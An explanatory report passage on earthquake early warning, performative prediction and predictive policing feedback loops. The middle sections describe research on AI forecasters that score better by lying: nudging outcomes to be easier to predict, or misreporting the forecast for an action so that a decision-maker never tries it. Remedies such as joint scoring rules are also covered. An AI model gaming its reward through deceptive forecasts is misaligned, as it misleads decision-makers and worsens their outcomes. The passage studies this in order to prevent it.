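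The ideal system needs about 4 seconds to tell that an earthquake will reach about magnitude 6.7, which is enough to cause 2% shaking in a town 100 kilometres away. The S-waves take about 29 seconds to reach the town, so it gets about 25 seconds of warning. For 10% shaking in a town 65 kilometres away, the earthquake must reach magnitude 8, and the system needs about 18 seconds to tell that it will. The S-waves reach the town at about the same time, so it gets little or no warning.

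Minson and Meier's team also simulated a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off northern California and runs down the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. This is close to the best case for warning the city of a large earthquake, because it starts far away.

| Time since the start | Magnitude so far | Shaking expected in San Francisco | Warning before shaking of that strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
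| 20 seconds | 7.0 | 2% | 48 seconds |
| 38 seconds | 7.4 | 5% | 33 seconds |
| 54 seconds | 7.6 | 10% | 19 seconds |
| 67 seconds | 7.7 | 20% | 8 seconds |

Someone who acts on the first line has about 55 seconds before the very strong shaking arrives, compared with 8 seconds for someone who waits until the system predicts very strong shaking. But at 20 seconds the rupture is more likely to stop than to grow to magnitude 8, and if it stops, San Francisco will feel little.

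The places that shake hardest get the least warning because very strong shaking occurs only close to the rupture, where the waves don't have far to travel. In the earlier worked example, waiting for better information was often the best choice because late action still prevented most of the loss. But in an earthquake, the confirming evidence arrives at almost the same time as the damage.

### Trains that brake by themselves

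Japan's bullet trains have a system that cuts power to the line when a seismograph records shaking above a set level, and the emergency brakes come on about three seconds later, according to the Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters*. On 11 March 2011, a seismograph on a coastal island detected the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake 12 to 15 seconds before shaking strong enough to halt services reached the Sendai area, the railway company JR East (2011) reported. The system cut power along about 170 kilometres of track.

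Trains travelling at about 270 kilometres an hour had slowed to about 100 before the strongest shaking arrived, according to the Government of Japan (2013). Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the trains had lost more than 85% of theirs. No bullet train in passenger service derailed. The trigger did not need a magnitude estimate, because it responded to S-waves that had reached the coast but not yet the trains.

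The warning helped a test train entering Sendai station at about 72 kilometres an hour much less. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2013), which investigated the accident, found that the driver felt strong shaking and noticed the stop signal at the same moment.

BART, a San Francisco Bay Area railway, brakes more gently. It receives alerts from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) warning system for the West Coast. In Streetsblog California's *Is BART Ready for the Big One* (2016), BART director John McPartland explained that trains slow at about the rate they use when entering a station, because harder braking risks "throwing and injuring passengers". The driver can still pull the emergency brake. McPartland spoke of 60 to 90 seconds of warning, which is realistic only for a distant earthquake. If the earthquake is close, shaking will begin while the trains are still slowing.

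A mistaken stop does a railway little harm, because the train can start again. Every three months, BART triggers its system with a simulated earthquake while passengers are on board. In April 2025, automatic braking stopped three Metrolink trains on the line between Los Angeles and San Bernardino after a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, more than 100 kilometres away (Metrolink, 2025). Based on the 2018 paper's figures, a magnitude 5 earthquake should produce light or stronger shaking only within about 25 kilometres. The stops were probably unnecessary, but a railway has to accept many like them if it wants its trains to be moving slowly when a large earthquake hits.

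Operators can also reduce needless disruption by measuring shaking in a way that better predicts damage. JR East has separate levels of shaking for stopping trains, slowing them and letting them run normally. In 2005 it began to base these levels on the ground's velocity, which is a better guide to structural damage than the acceleration it had used before. It expected the change to reduce speed restrictions by about 30%, according to JR East's *Shinkansen Early Earthquake Detection System Improvements* (2005).

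### Why users need different thresholds

Even if a system knew an earthquake's final size at once, it could not predict exactly how hard one spot would shake. Actual shaking is quite often double or half what was expected. The 2019 paper by Minson and colleagues shows how this uncertainty affects alerts, using 10 million simulated earthquakes across California and a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20%.

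If the user acts whenever damage is more likely than not, the system misses 72% of the damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are so numerous that they cause most of the damaging shaking at any one place, but each one is so unlikely to cause damage there that the system doesn't send an alert. A lower threshold catches far more damaging earthquakes but produces many more false alarms.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the user does with the alert. In the paper's example, a printing firm can spend $200 to shut down its presses and avoid $1,000 of damage, a ratio of 5. For someone who gets under a desk, the ratio might be 100 or more. The last three columns of the table show the share of the preventable loss that each user would save after subtracting the cost of every action, needed or not, calculated from the paper's alert rates using its cost formula.

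| Acts when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Saving at ratio 100 | Saving at ratio 5 | Saving at ratio 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |

In the bottom row, the system catches 73 of every 100 damaging earthquakes and sends about 243 alerts in all. The printing firm pays for 243 shutdowns and 27 jammed presses, about $76,000 in total, compared with $100,000 without the system. A user whose action costs half as much as the damage would pay almost 50% more with the system than without it, and should use the middle row instead. This matches the cost-loss rule, which sets that user's threshold at 50%.

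No single public alert can suit all of these users. A railway or factory can apply its own threshold to the estimate of shaking, and some users should not act on the estimate at all. Minson and Baltay's team doubt that early warning is a good tool for nuclear power plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million. But for users who lose little by taking protective action, the best threshold is so low that most alerts will be false.

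### The Android network

Networks of seismographs are expensive, and many countries at risk of earthquakes have none. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones instead. When a stationary phone detects sudden movement like an earthquake wave's, it sends a message with its rough location to Google's servers. The servers check whether messages from many phones fit the pattern of an earthquake spreading outwards, and estimate its size and position.

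People who are expected to feel weak or light shaking get a "Be Aware" notification. Those expected to feel stronger shaking get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and makes a loud noise even if the phone is on silent. The two alerts resemble the two-stage triggers used before floods, except that each person gets the one that matches the shaking expected at their location.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) covers the Android network's first three years, when it detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and delivered alerts in 98 countries. About 60 earthquakes a month were large enough for alerts, which went to phones some 18 million times a month, according to *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025). Google says 2.5 billion people have access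 to an earthquake warning system, up from 250 million in 2019.

More than 1.5 million people answered a survey attached to the alerts, and 85% of them had felt shaking. The alert reached 36% before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it, so most respondents got no advance warning. The system did better in the magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a median warning of 56 seconds for weak shaking. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that people who felt moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds. Stronger shaking came with less warning, as expected from the physics.

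### Turkey, February 2023

When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at 04:17 on 6 February 2023, the network estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, which would have released tens of thousands of times less energy. Google could have sent its "Take Action" alert to ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre, giving some of them up to 35 seconds of warning, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, but it sent only 469. Another half a million people got the "Be Aware" alert, which does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting and so was little use to anyone asleep. More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and a second one later the same day.

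Google later changed the algorithm and tested the new version on data from the first earthquake. This time it produced ten million "Take Action" alerts. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew about this earthquake when they changed the algorithm, so the test is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

Other work suggests that such a large error was avoidable. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, replayed the seismograph records through EPIC, one of the algorithms in ShakeAlert. EPIC issued its first estimate, magnitude 5.6, after 4.6 seconds, and its estimates never rose above 6.7. The rupture began on a side fault and spread to the main one. EPIC, which uses at most four seconds of data from each station, missed the second stage. Yet places with strong shaking could have had up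 to 20 seconds of warning, allowing for delivery delays, if people received alerts whenever the system predicted weak or light shaking. A low alert threshold can therefore make up for an estimate that is one magnitude too small, but probably not for one that is three too small.

The next big test came on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela, which has no national warning system. Google's alerts reached 11.4 million people between a few seconds and two minutes before the shaking, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela’s quakes* (2026). In some videos, the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds after the phone sounds. This is much better than in Turkey, but the videos leave out people whose phones stayed silent. PAHO's *Earthquakes in Venezuela (M7.2 and M7.5) Situation Report #1* (2026) estimates that about 3.9 million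 people were exposed to severe shaking. The fairest measure of the system would be how many of them got the loud alert in time to move.

### Alerts for earthquakes that never happened

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that the system had previously sent alerts too widely, but had never sent a completely false one.

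USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a faulty communications link with Reno, a fourth had broken down, and a fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. EPIC needs signals from at least four stations before it declares an earthquake. This is a good safeguard if stations fail independently, but in Nevada a single fault produced three of the signals. USGS is changing how the software recognises false signals while trying to keep alerts as fast as before.

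Google's false alarms had a similar origin. Three of the 1,279 events that set off Android alerts up to March 2024 were not earthquakes, according to *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025). Two were thunderstorms that shook many phones at once, and Google has since improved the way its software models sound waves. In the third case, a different warning system sent an alert that made phones vibrate. Google's own alerts don't make phones vibrate, because that would spoil the readings the system needs to refine its estimate.

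Three false alerts in 1,279 is an impressive record, but it counts only alerts sent when there was no earthquake. In this report's sense, someone who takes cover for a real earthquake too weak to feel has also had a false alarm. The Star's *How some Venezuelans' smartphones warned of quake* (2026) reports that Google also had to apologise in February 2025 for a false alarm in Brazil.

### Do false alarms wear out trust?

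In Google's own survey, 79% of people who received an alert and felt nothing still rated it very helpful, and 84% of all respondents said they would trust the system more next time, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*. These results give some reason to doubt Stogaitis's warning that overestimating an earthquake can lead to false alarms that "erode public trust". Needless alerts may also be useful practice, according to Temblor's *Earthquake Early Warning*, because people don't know how they will react until an alert comes.

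However, the survey is weak evidence of how people respond to repeated false alarms. People who had already switched the alerts off could not answer it, and most of those who felt nothing had still been warned of a real earthquake. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to follow the same people through several false alarms and see whether they still took cover.

In *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 511 posts about Android's alerts for the April 2025 earthquake. People who thought an alert was inaccurate overwhelmingly called it useless, which supports the worry about trust. But they judged accuracy largely by timing, and were harsh about alerts that came during or after the shaking. Only 35 posts complained about the system. Four of these said the warning was too short, and the rest came from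 people who had expected an alert and got none. Because the earthquake was real, the posts are little evidence of anger at false alarms, but they do show that missed alerts also reduce trust.

For someone who loses almost nothing by taking cover, the table above shows that acting at a 10% chance of damage catches 73% of damaging earthquakes, compared with 28% at a 50% chance. These figures suggest that even if the higher threshold caused no fatigue, the lower one would protect more people unless its false alarms led over 60% of recipients to stop responding. The surveys give no sign of a drop in response that large.

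Operators may still set thresholds too high, because a false alarm embarrasses them much faster than a miss. Everyone who received the Nevada alert soon knew it was wrong. California's governor linked it to federal funding cuts and lawmakers sent a letter, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin. After the Turkish earthquake, BBC reporters spent months looking for anyone who had received a "Take Action" alert in time, and Google told them that the system had "performed well". Google's researchers published the number of alerts the system had sent more than two years after the earthquake.

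## Forecasts that change what they predict

An earthquake alert doesn't change how hard the ground shakes, but people respond to forecasts about themselves, and their response can change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crowd driving home from a concert. A navigation service predicts that a small country road will be the fastest way out, but many drivers then take it and the resulting jam makes the prediction wrong. Conversely, if a bank predicts that an applicant will probably default on a loan, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

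A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, while the navigation service's is self-defeating because acting on it makes the outcome less likely. Either kind of prediction can turn out right or wrong. If a bank forecasts a 10% risk and thereby raises it to 15%, its prediction is self-fulfilling but too low. Similar feedback loops arise when police use crime forecasts to choose where to patrol, which affects where they record crime, and when treatment hides how ill a patient would have become without it.

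### Can a public forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so undermine itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. The argument can be pictured as a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it leads to on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true wherever the curve of outcomes meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast stays correct after publication.

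Suppose that a bank's forecast f affects a group of borrowers through the interest rate, and that the probability of default is

0.2 + 0.5 × f.

The forecast that comes true is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

The bank doesn't know this formula, but it can train a model on its records and retrain it as new ones come in. If it starts by forecasting 0, 20% of borrowers default. It retrains and forecasts 0.2, which raises defaults to 30%. The next forecasts are 0.3 and 0.35, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.4. Once the forecast reaches 0.4, it matches the records. But the records don't show that half of the defaults would have been avoided if the bank had treated everyone as safe.

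*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a grimmer case. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. The prediction then appears correct in the hospital's records.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. Training normally assumes a fixed source of data. They instead let the data depend on the model that an organisation deploys. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty for error, on a case z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

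PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice, because changing them changes both the predictions and the cases on which someone will judge those predictions. This leads to two definitions of a good model. A performatively optimal model, θₒ, has the lowest performative risk of all:

θₒ minimises PR(θ).

A performatively stable model, θₛ, is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

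θₛ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ).

Retraining a stable model leaves it unchanged. In the bank's case, θ is the forecast f, and the stable forecast is 0.4. That forecast is not optimal if the bank measures loss by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). Expected squared error is the sum of miscalibration, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability p, and p × (1 − p), the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast equals p.

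| Forecast | True probability of default | Miscalibration | Remaining uncertainty | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Forecasting 0 gives the smallest error, although 20% of the borrowers then default. The forecast is wrong, but it makes the borrowers easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the miscalibration adds. Rewarding accuracy can therefore favour a false forecast that changes the outcome over a true one.

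Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between "learning", which means fitting current data better, and "steering", which means moving the data to where errors are smaller. A bank that only learns would never find the forecast of 0. On records from when the bank forecast 0.4, a forecast of 0 has an expected error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the forecast of 0.4. The error falls to 0.20 only after the bank deploys the new forecast and the borrowers get cheaper loans, so the bank has to try a forecast that looks worse on its existing data to discover the improvement.

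### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's parameters change by some distance, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε times that distance. The "earth mover's distance" measures the distribution's movement as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward on either side of the best model. The smoothness β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change.

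The proof compares each change in the model with the one before. A change in the model moves the data by at most ε times as much, and a shift in the data moves the best model by at most β/γ times the shift. So each round of retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the last round did. If that number is below 1, the changes shrink towards zero. With squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the sensitivity ε only has to be below 1. The bank's sensitivity is 0.5, so each round halved the distance.

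If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. When they all hold, Perdomo and colleagues give a formula for the largest possible gap between the stable and optimal models. For the bank, the formula gives a maximum of 0.5, which is a weak guarantee when forecasts only run from 0 to 1. The actual gap is 0.4.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can even be the worst available. It also identifies a second limit on sensitivity, half the limit for retraining. Up to this second limit, and under a further condition that the bank example meets, performative risk never curves downward, so one can search for the optimal model by repeatedly taking small steps that reduce the risk. The bank is exactly at this limit, and its risk is a straight line.

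If the bank's formula uses 0.6 instead of 0.5, retraining still settles, this time at a forecast of 0.5, where the expected squared error is 0.25, higher than at any other forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both have an expected squared error of 0.20, so this measure doesn't distinguish between them, even though 20% of borrowers default after a forecast of 0 and 80% after a forecast of 1.

Miller and colleagues suggest first estimating how the data respond to different models and then choosing the model with the lowest performative risk. This requires deploying several models or knowing the response in some other way. The choice of loss also matters more, because the method will steer people towards whatever reduces that loss.

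### Paying forecasters for accuracy

The bank retrained without accounting for its own influence. A forecaster who understood that influence and was paid for accuracy would have a reason to exploit it. Organisations normally pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Squared error and the logarithmic score commonly used to train language models are both proper scoring rules. But honesty is guaranteed to earn the most only if the forecast has no effect on the event.

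Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without that assumption. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, as 0.4 does for the bank. For every scoring rule that normally makes honesty the only best policy, they found cases where a different forecast scores higher. When the world's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

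The reason is that a small lie barely reduces accuracy, while its effect on the world grows in proportion to its size. If the bank's forecaster lowers the forecast from 0.40 to 0.39, miscalibration rises by 0.000025 and the remaining uncertainty falls by about 0.001, so the forecaster gains about forty times as much as it loses.

With two outcomes and squared error, these lies can make the forecast wrong by up to half the strength of the feedback, which would be 25 percentage points for the bank. The highest-scoring forecast in the bank example is off by 20 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, and reported that errors above 5–10% were common. These were toy models, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a real forecaster would lie.

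With only two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the payments become absurd. The forecaster might gain millions of dollars from accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

Even an honest forecaster faces a problem when several different forecasts would each prove correct if made. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The forecast influences whether readers withdraw their money, and under the formula they use, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

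One remedy is to train the AI to treat the outcome as given while it adjusts its forecast, much as the lending bank did when it retrained. The AI then has no incentive to choose between the correct forecasts, but its forecast still influences the outcome. In the bank-run formula, retraining from a first forecast of 55% ends at 10%, while retraining from 65% ends at 90%, so whether the bank survives would depend on which forecast the training happened to start from.

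In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed instead that an AI predict a world its answer can't affect. For example, one could lock away a random share of its forecasts unread and score it only on those, so that steering events wouldn't raise its score. The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. In the lending example, the AI should answer 0.2 if an unread forecast affects borrowers no more than a forecast of 0 does. Once the bank reads that answer and sets its interest rates accordingly, 30% of borrowers default, so 0.2 is a good forecast only of what would happen if nobody acted on it.

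### A forecast that prevents its own event

An agency deciding whether to act needs to know how likely the event is if it does nothing. Suppose that chance is 40% and the event would do 100 in damage. Acting costs 15 and cuts the chance to 10%, so it prevents three quarters of the damage, or 75. By the cost-loss rule, the agency acts when the forecast chance without action is at least 15/75, or 20%.

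No forecast is correct here. If the forecast is 0.2 or more, the agency acts and the true probability is 0.1. Otherwise it does nothing, and the true probability is 0.4. The argument from 1954 fails because the true probability jumps from 0.4 to 0.1 at the threshold, without ever equaling the forecast.

Retraining makes the agency alternate between acting and doing nothing. When it forecasts 0.4, it acts, and the event happens 10% of the time. After retraining on those records, it forecasts 0.1 and does nothing, and the event happens 40% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler version in which the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Acting costs the agency 25 on average, including the damage that still occurs, and doing nothing costs 40. The agency should therefore act every time, but by alternating it pays an average of 32.5.

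Any system with a trigger has such a break. The guarantee for retraining does not cover these systems, because a tiny change in the forecast can have a large effect. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of success is below a cut-off.

Perdomo proved that a forecaster can still be calibrated, however the forecasts affect the outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random. The forecaster starts with an algorithm that remains calibrated in the long run even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster runs this algorithm for many rounds, keeps the forecasting rule from every round, and then picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.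 The forecasts can be calibrated within many groups of people as well as overall.

For the agency, this could mean forecasting 0.2 two times out of three and 0.199 otherwise. It would act in two thirds of cases, and the event would happen 20% of the time, so the forecasts would look accurate to anyone who checked the records. But the agency would leave a random third of cases unprotected, and its average cost would be 30, compared with 25 if it always acted.

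In Perdomo's own example, which is even worse, the forecasts all lie close to one half and are almost perfectly calibrated, but their squared error is about as large as possible in that setting. Always forecasting 0, or always 1, would cut the error from 0.25 to 0.01. Calibration is a sensible minimum standard for forecasts that don't affect the outcome, but it doesn't show that a performative forecast is useful.

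### Conditional forecasts

The agency can avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, 0.4 if it does nothing and 0.1 if it acts. Both stay correct whatever it decides. A forecast stated separately for each possible action is called a conditional forecast. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

In the cost-loss rule, p is the probability of the event if nobody acts, which is 0.4. The agency went wrong by using 0.1, which it had measured while it was acting. Any system that trains on records of its own successful interventions can make this mistake, including the aid agency discussed earlier, which acts when hunger is predicted.

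*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that conditional forecasts solve the problem when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The paper proves that if one knows only which things can affect which, and not how strongly, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

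The condition often fails when people know about the forecast. A bank could account for the effect of the interest rate by forecasting default separately for each rate. But Kehrenberg and colleagues note that customers may also change their payment patterns to get a better score from the model. That influence doesn't pass through the interest rate, so the bank would need further conditions in its forecast to cover it.

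#### Actions that nobody takes

Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to cheat. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), in which a decision-maker chooses between two actions and wants the one more likely to succeed. The strong action succeeds 50% of the time and the weak action 25%. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the decision-maker takes the strong action, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the strong action, the decision-maker takes the weak one, and the expected error falls to about 0.19 because the weak action's outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster scores better, but the decision-maker's chance of success is halved. The decision-maker doesn't discover the lie because the strong action is never tried.

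Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this kind of manipulation for every way forecasts might influence decisions. One of their two remedies is to pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen action turns out, plus a bonus for accuracy. In the example, the forecaster then earns twice as much from the outcome payment by being honest as by lying. The bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference in how well the actions turn out, so the decision-maker needs a rough lower bound on that difference.

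Alternatively, the decision-maker can score the forecaster only on miscalibration and ignore the remaining uncertainty, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering towards cases that are easy to predict. Estimating miscalibration requires several outcomes under the same forecast, so this method doesn't work for one-off decisions.

Neither remedy ensures that forecasts for untaken actions are true. A forecaster who lied about the strong action and told the truth about the weak one would have no measured miscalibration, the same as an honest forecaster. The remedies remove the benefit of lying but don't penalize it. To make honesty strictly better for every action, the decision-maker must sometimes take each one.

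Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in 2011. The decision-maker chooses partly at random and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the apparently worse action has a one-in-ten chance, its score is multiplied by ten whenever it is chosen. Both actions then carry equal weight in the forecaster's average score, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. However, the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse. For the agency, this means sometimes doing nothing when it expects a 40% chance of the event, because if it always acts, it will never learn whether the 40% is still right.

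Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the need for random choices by using two or more forecasters. Each is scored on how much more accurate it is than its rivals, so one's gain is another's loss. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a case that is easy to predict, because its rivals find it equally easy. Hudson proved that this method lets the decision-maker get honest conditional forecasts and always take the best action, and that only zero-sum competition of this kind can do so. In a toy environment, training with competition also eliminated steering from a model faster and more fully than removing the reward for steering did.

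This looks like the most practical of the schemes for AI forecasters, since running a second model is usually a smaller burden than deliberately making bad decisions. Competition gives forecasters a reason to report their actual estimates, but those estimates may still be wrong. If two models learned from the same records, and the agency acted in every recorded case, both may be wrong about what happens when it doesn't act.

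### When influence is the aim

Much of this theory treats influence as a problem, but many organisations make predictions so they can change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. If the help works, the predictions will look too pessimistic, which is the result the schools want.

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that institutions should judge a model by whether it produces better results than their current practice, which may be a manual rule, an informal habit or doing nothing. They also criticise researchers for seeking a stable point when the model and the institution keep changing each other.

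They are right about the schools, but it follows that the objective should be welfare, not accuracy. The mathematics allows this because, as Perdomo notes, the loss can measure the outcome itself instead of the gap between forecast and outcome. In the version of the bank example with 0.6 in the formula, a default rate of 20% scored no better than one of 80% under squared error. If the loss is the number of defaults, 20% scores better.

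But it would be a mistake to apply the welfare objective to the forecast itself. A forecast of 0 minimises defaults, but it is false, and a bank that relied on it would set aside no money for the 20% of loans that fail. People would also stop believing a forecaster's numbers if they learned that the numbers were chosen for their effect, and the effect would fade. Fybish and Susnjak report a similar worry from Khosrowi, who thinks that welcoming a model's influence may let values shape the model in ways that damage its credibility, while merely correcting for the influence may waste the good it could do.

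Conditional forecasts can avoid this problem by separating prediction from decision. The forecaster reports the probability of the event under each action as accurately as possible. The decision-maker then compares the consequences and chooses the action that best serves welfare. The agency would see an average loss of 40 if it does nothing and 25 if it acts, so it could act without anyone distorting the forecast. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a loss and for whom, which De Unánue and Sobrino rightly call a political decision that technicians should not make alone.

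Once a model has replaced an organisation's current practice, nobody can observe how that practice would have done on the same cases. A comparison of the two will therefore grow out of date unless the organisation keeps handling some cases in the old way.

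## Predictive policing

Predictive policing is the use of software to forecast crime so that police can act before it happens. Some systems mark small areas where a burglary or car theft seems likely in the next few hours, and police usually respond by sending a patrol car. Others score individuals on their risk of committing a violent crime or becoming the victim of one, and these scores can lead to a home visit, a roadside search or an arrest. Police have unusual influence over the data behind their forecasts, because many offences are recorded only when an officer is there to notice them.

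The best-known system for predicting where crime would happen was PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and many other American cities used in the 2010s. Chicago's police kept the best-known list of people predicted to be involved in crime. Both programmes have ended, but the US Border Patrol now flags drivers by their travel patterns, and the British government is paying for a national crime map.

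### How PredPol chose patrol areas

PredPol borrowed its model from earthquake aftershocks. It assumed that a burglary raises the chance of another one nearby for a while, since burglars often return to streets they know. The software divided a city into squares about 150 metres wide and estimated a crime rate for each. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the rate λ in a square at time t:

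λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum is over past crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each past crime triggers θ more on average, and ω controls how fast that effect fades.

Suppose θ is 0.2, ω is 0.1, and a square normally has one burglary every 50 days, a rate of 0.02 a day. A burglary there adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the rate, doubling it to 0.04. A week later, half of the increase has gone. Each day the software listed the squares with the highest rates, and officers patrolled them when they had time between calls.

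The formula's only input is recorded incidents, and it uses no data on race, income or who lives in a square. It therefore forecasts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

### The feedback loop

Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but last year's records show 60 offences in district A and 40 in district B because police spent more time in A. The software therefore sends 60% of the patrols to A. Officers find offences roughly in proportion to the time they spend looking, so 60% of the new records also come from A. The forecast has led to records that appear to confirm it, and the next forecast is again 60 to 40, even though the amount of dealing in each district has not changed.

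Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve* (2016). They compared police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in some areas. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other parts of the city, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

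Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of a year. It mostly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. Black residents would have been about twice as likely as white residents to live where it sent police, though the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. The forecasts for those places then rose further and further above the original forecasts.

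This was a simulation, and PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime for any of its customers. Brian MacDonald of PredPol explained in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". This is a fair defence of the product, but in making it PredPol also concedes that the loop is a real danger with such data. Others objected that PredPol learned from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were crime reports too. The distinction matters little for drugs, because buyers and sellers seldom call the police, so most reports start with an officer.

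#### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a mathematical model based on an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B. Every day, someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer will go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

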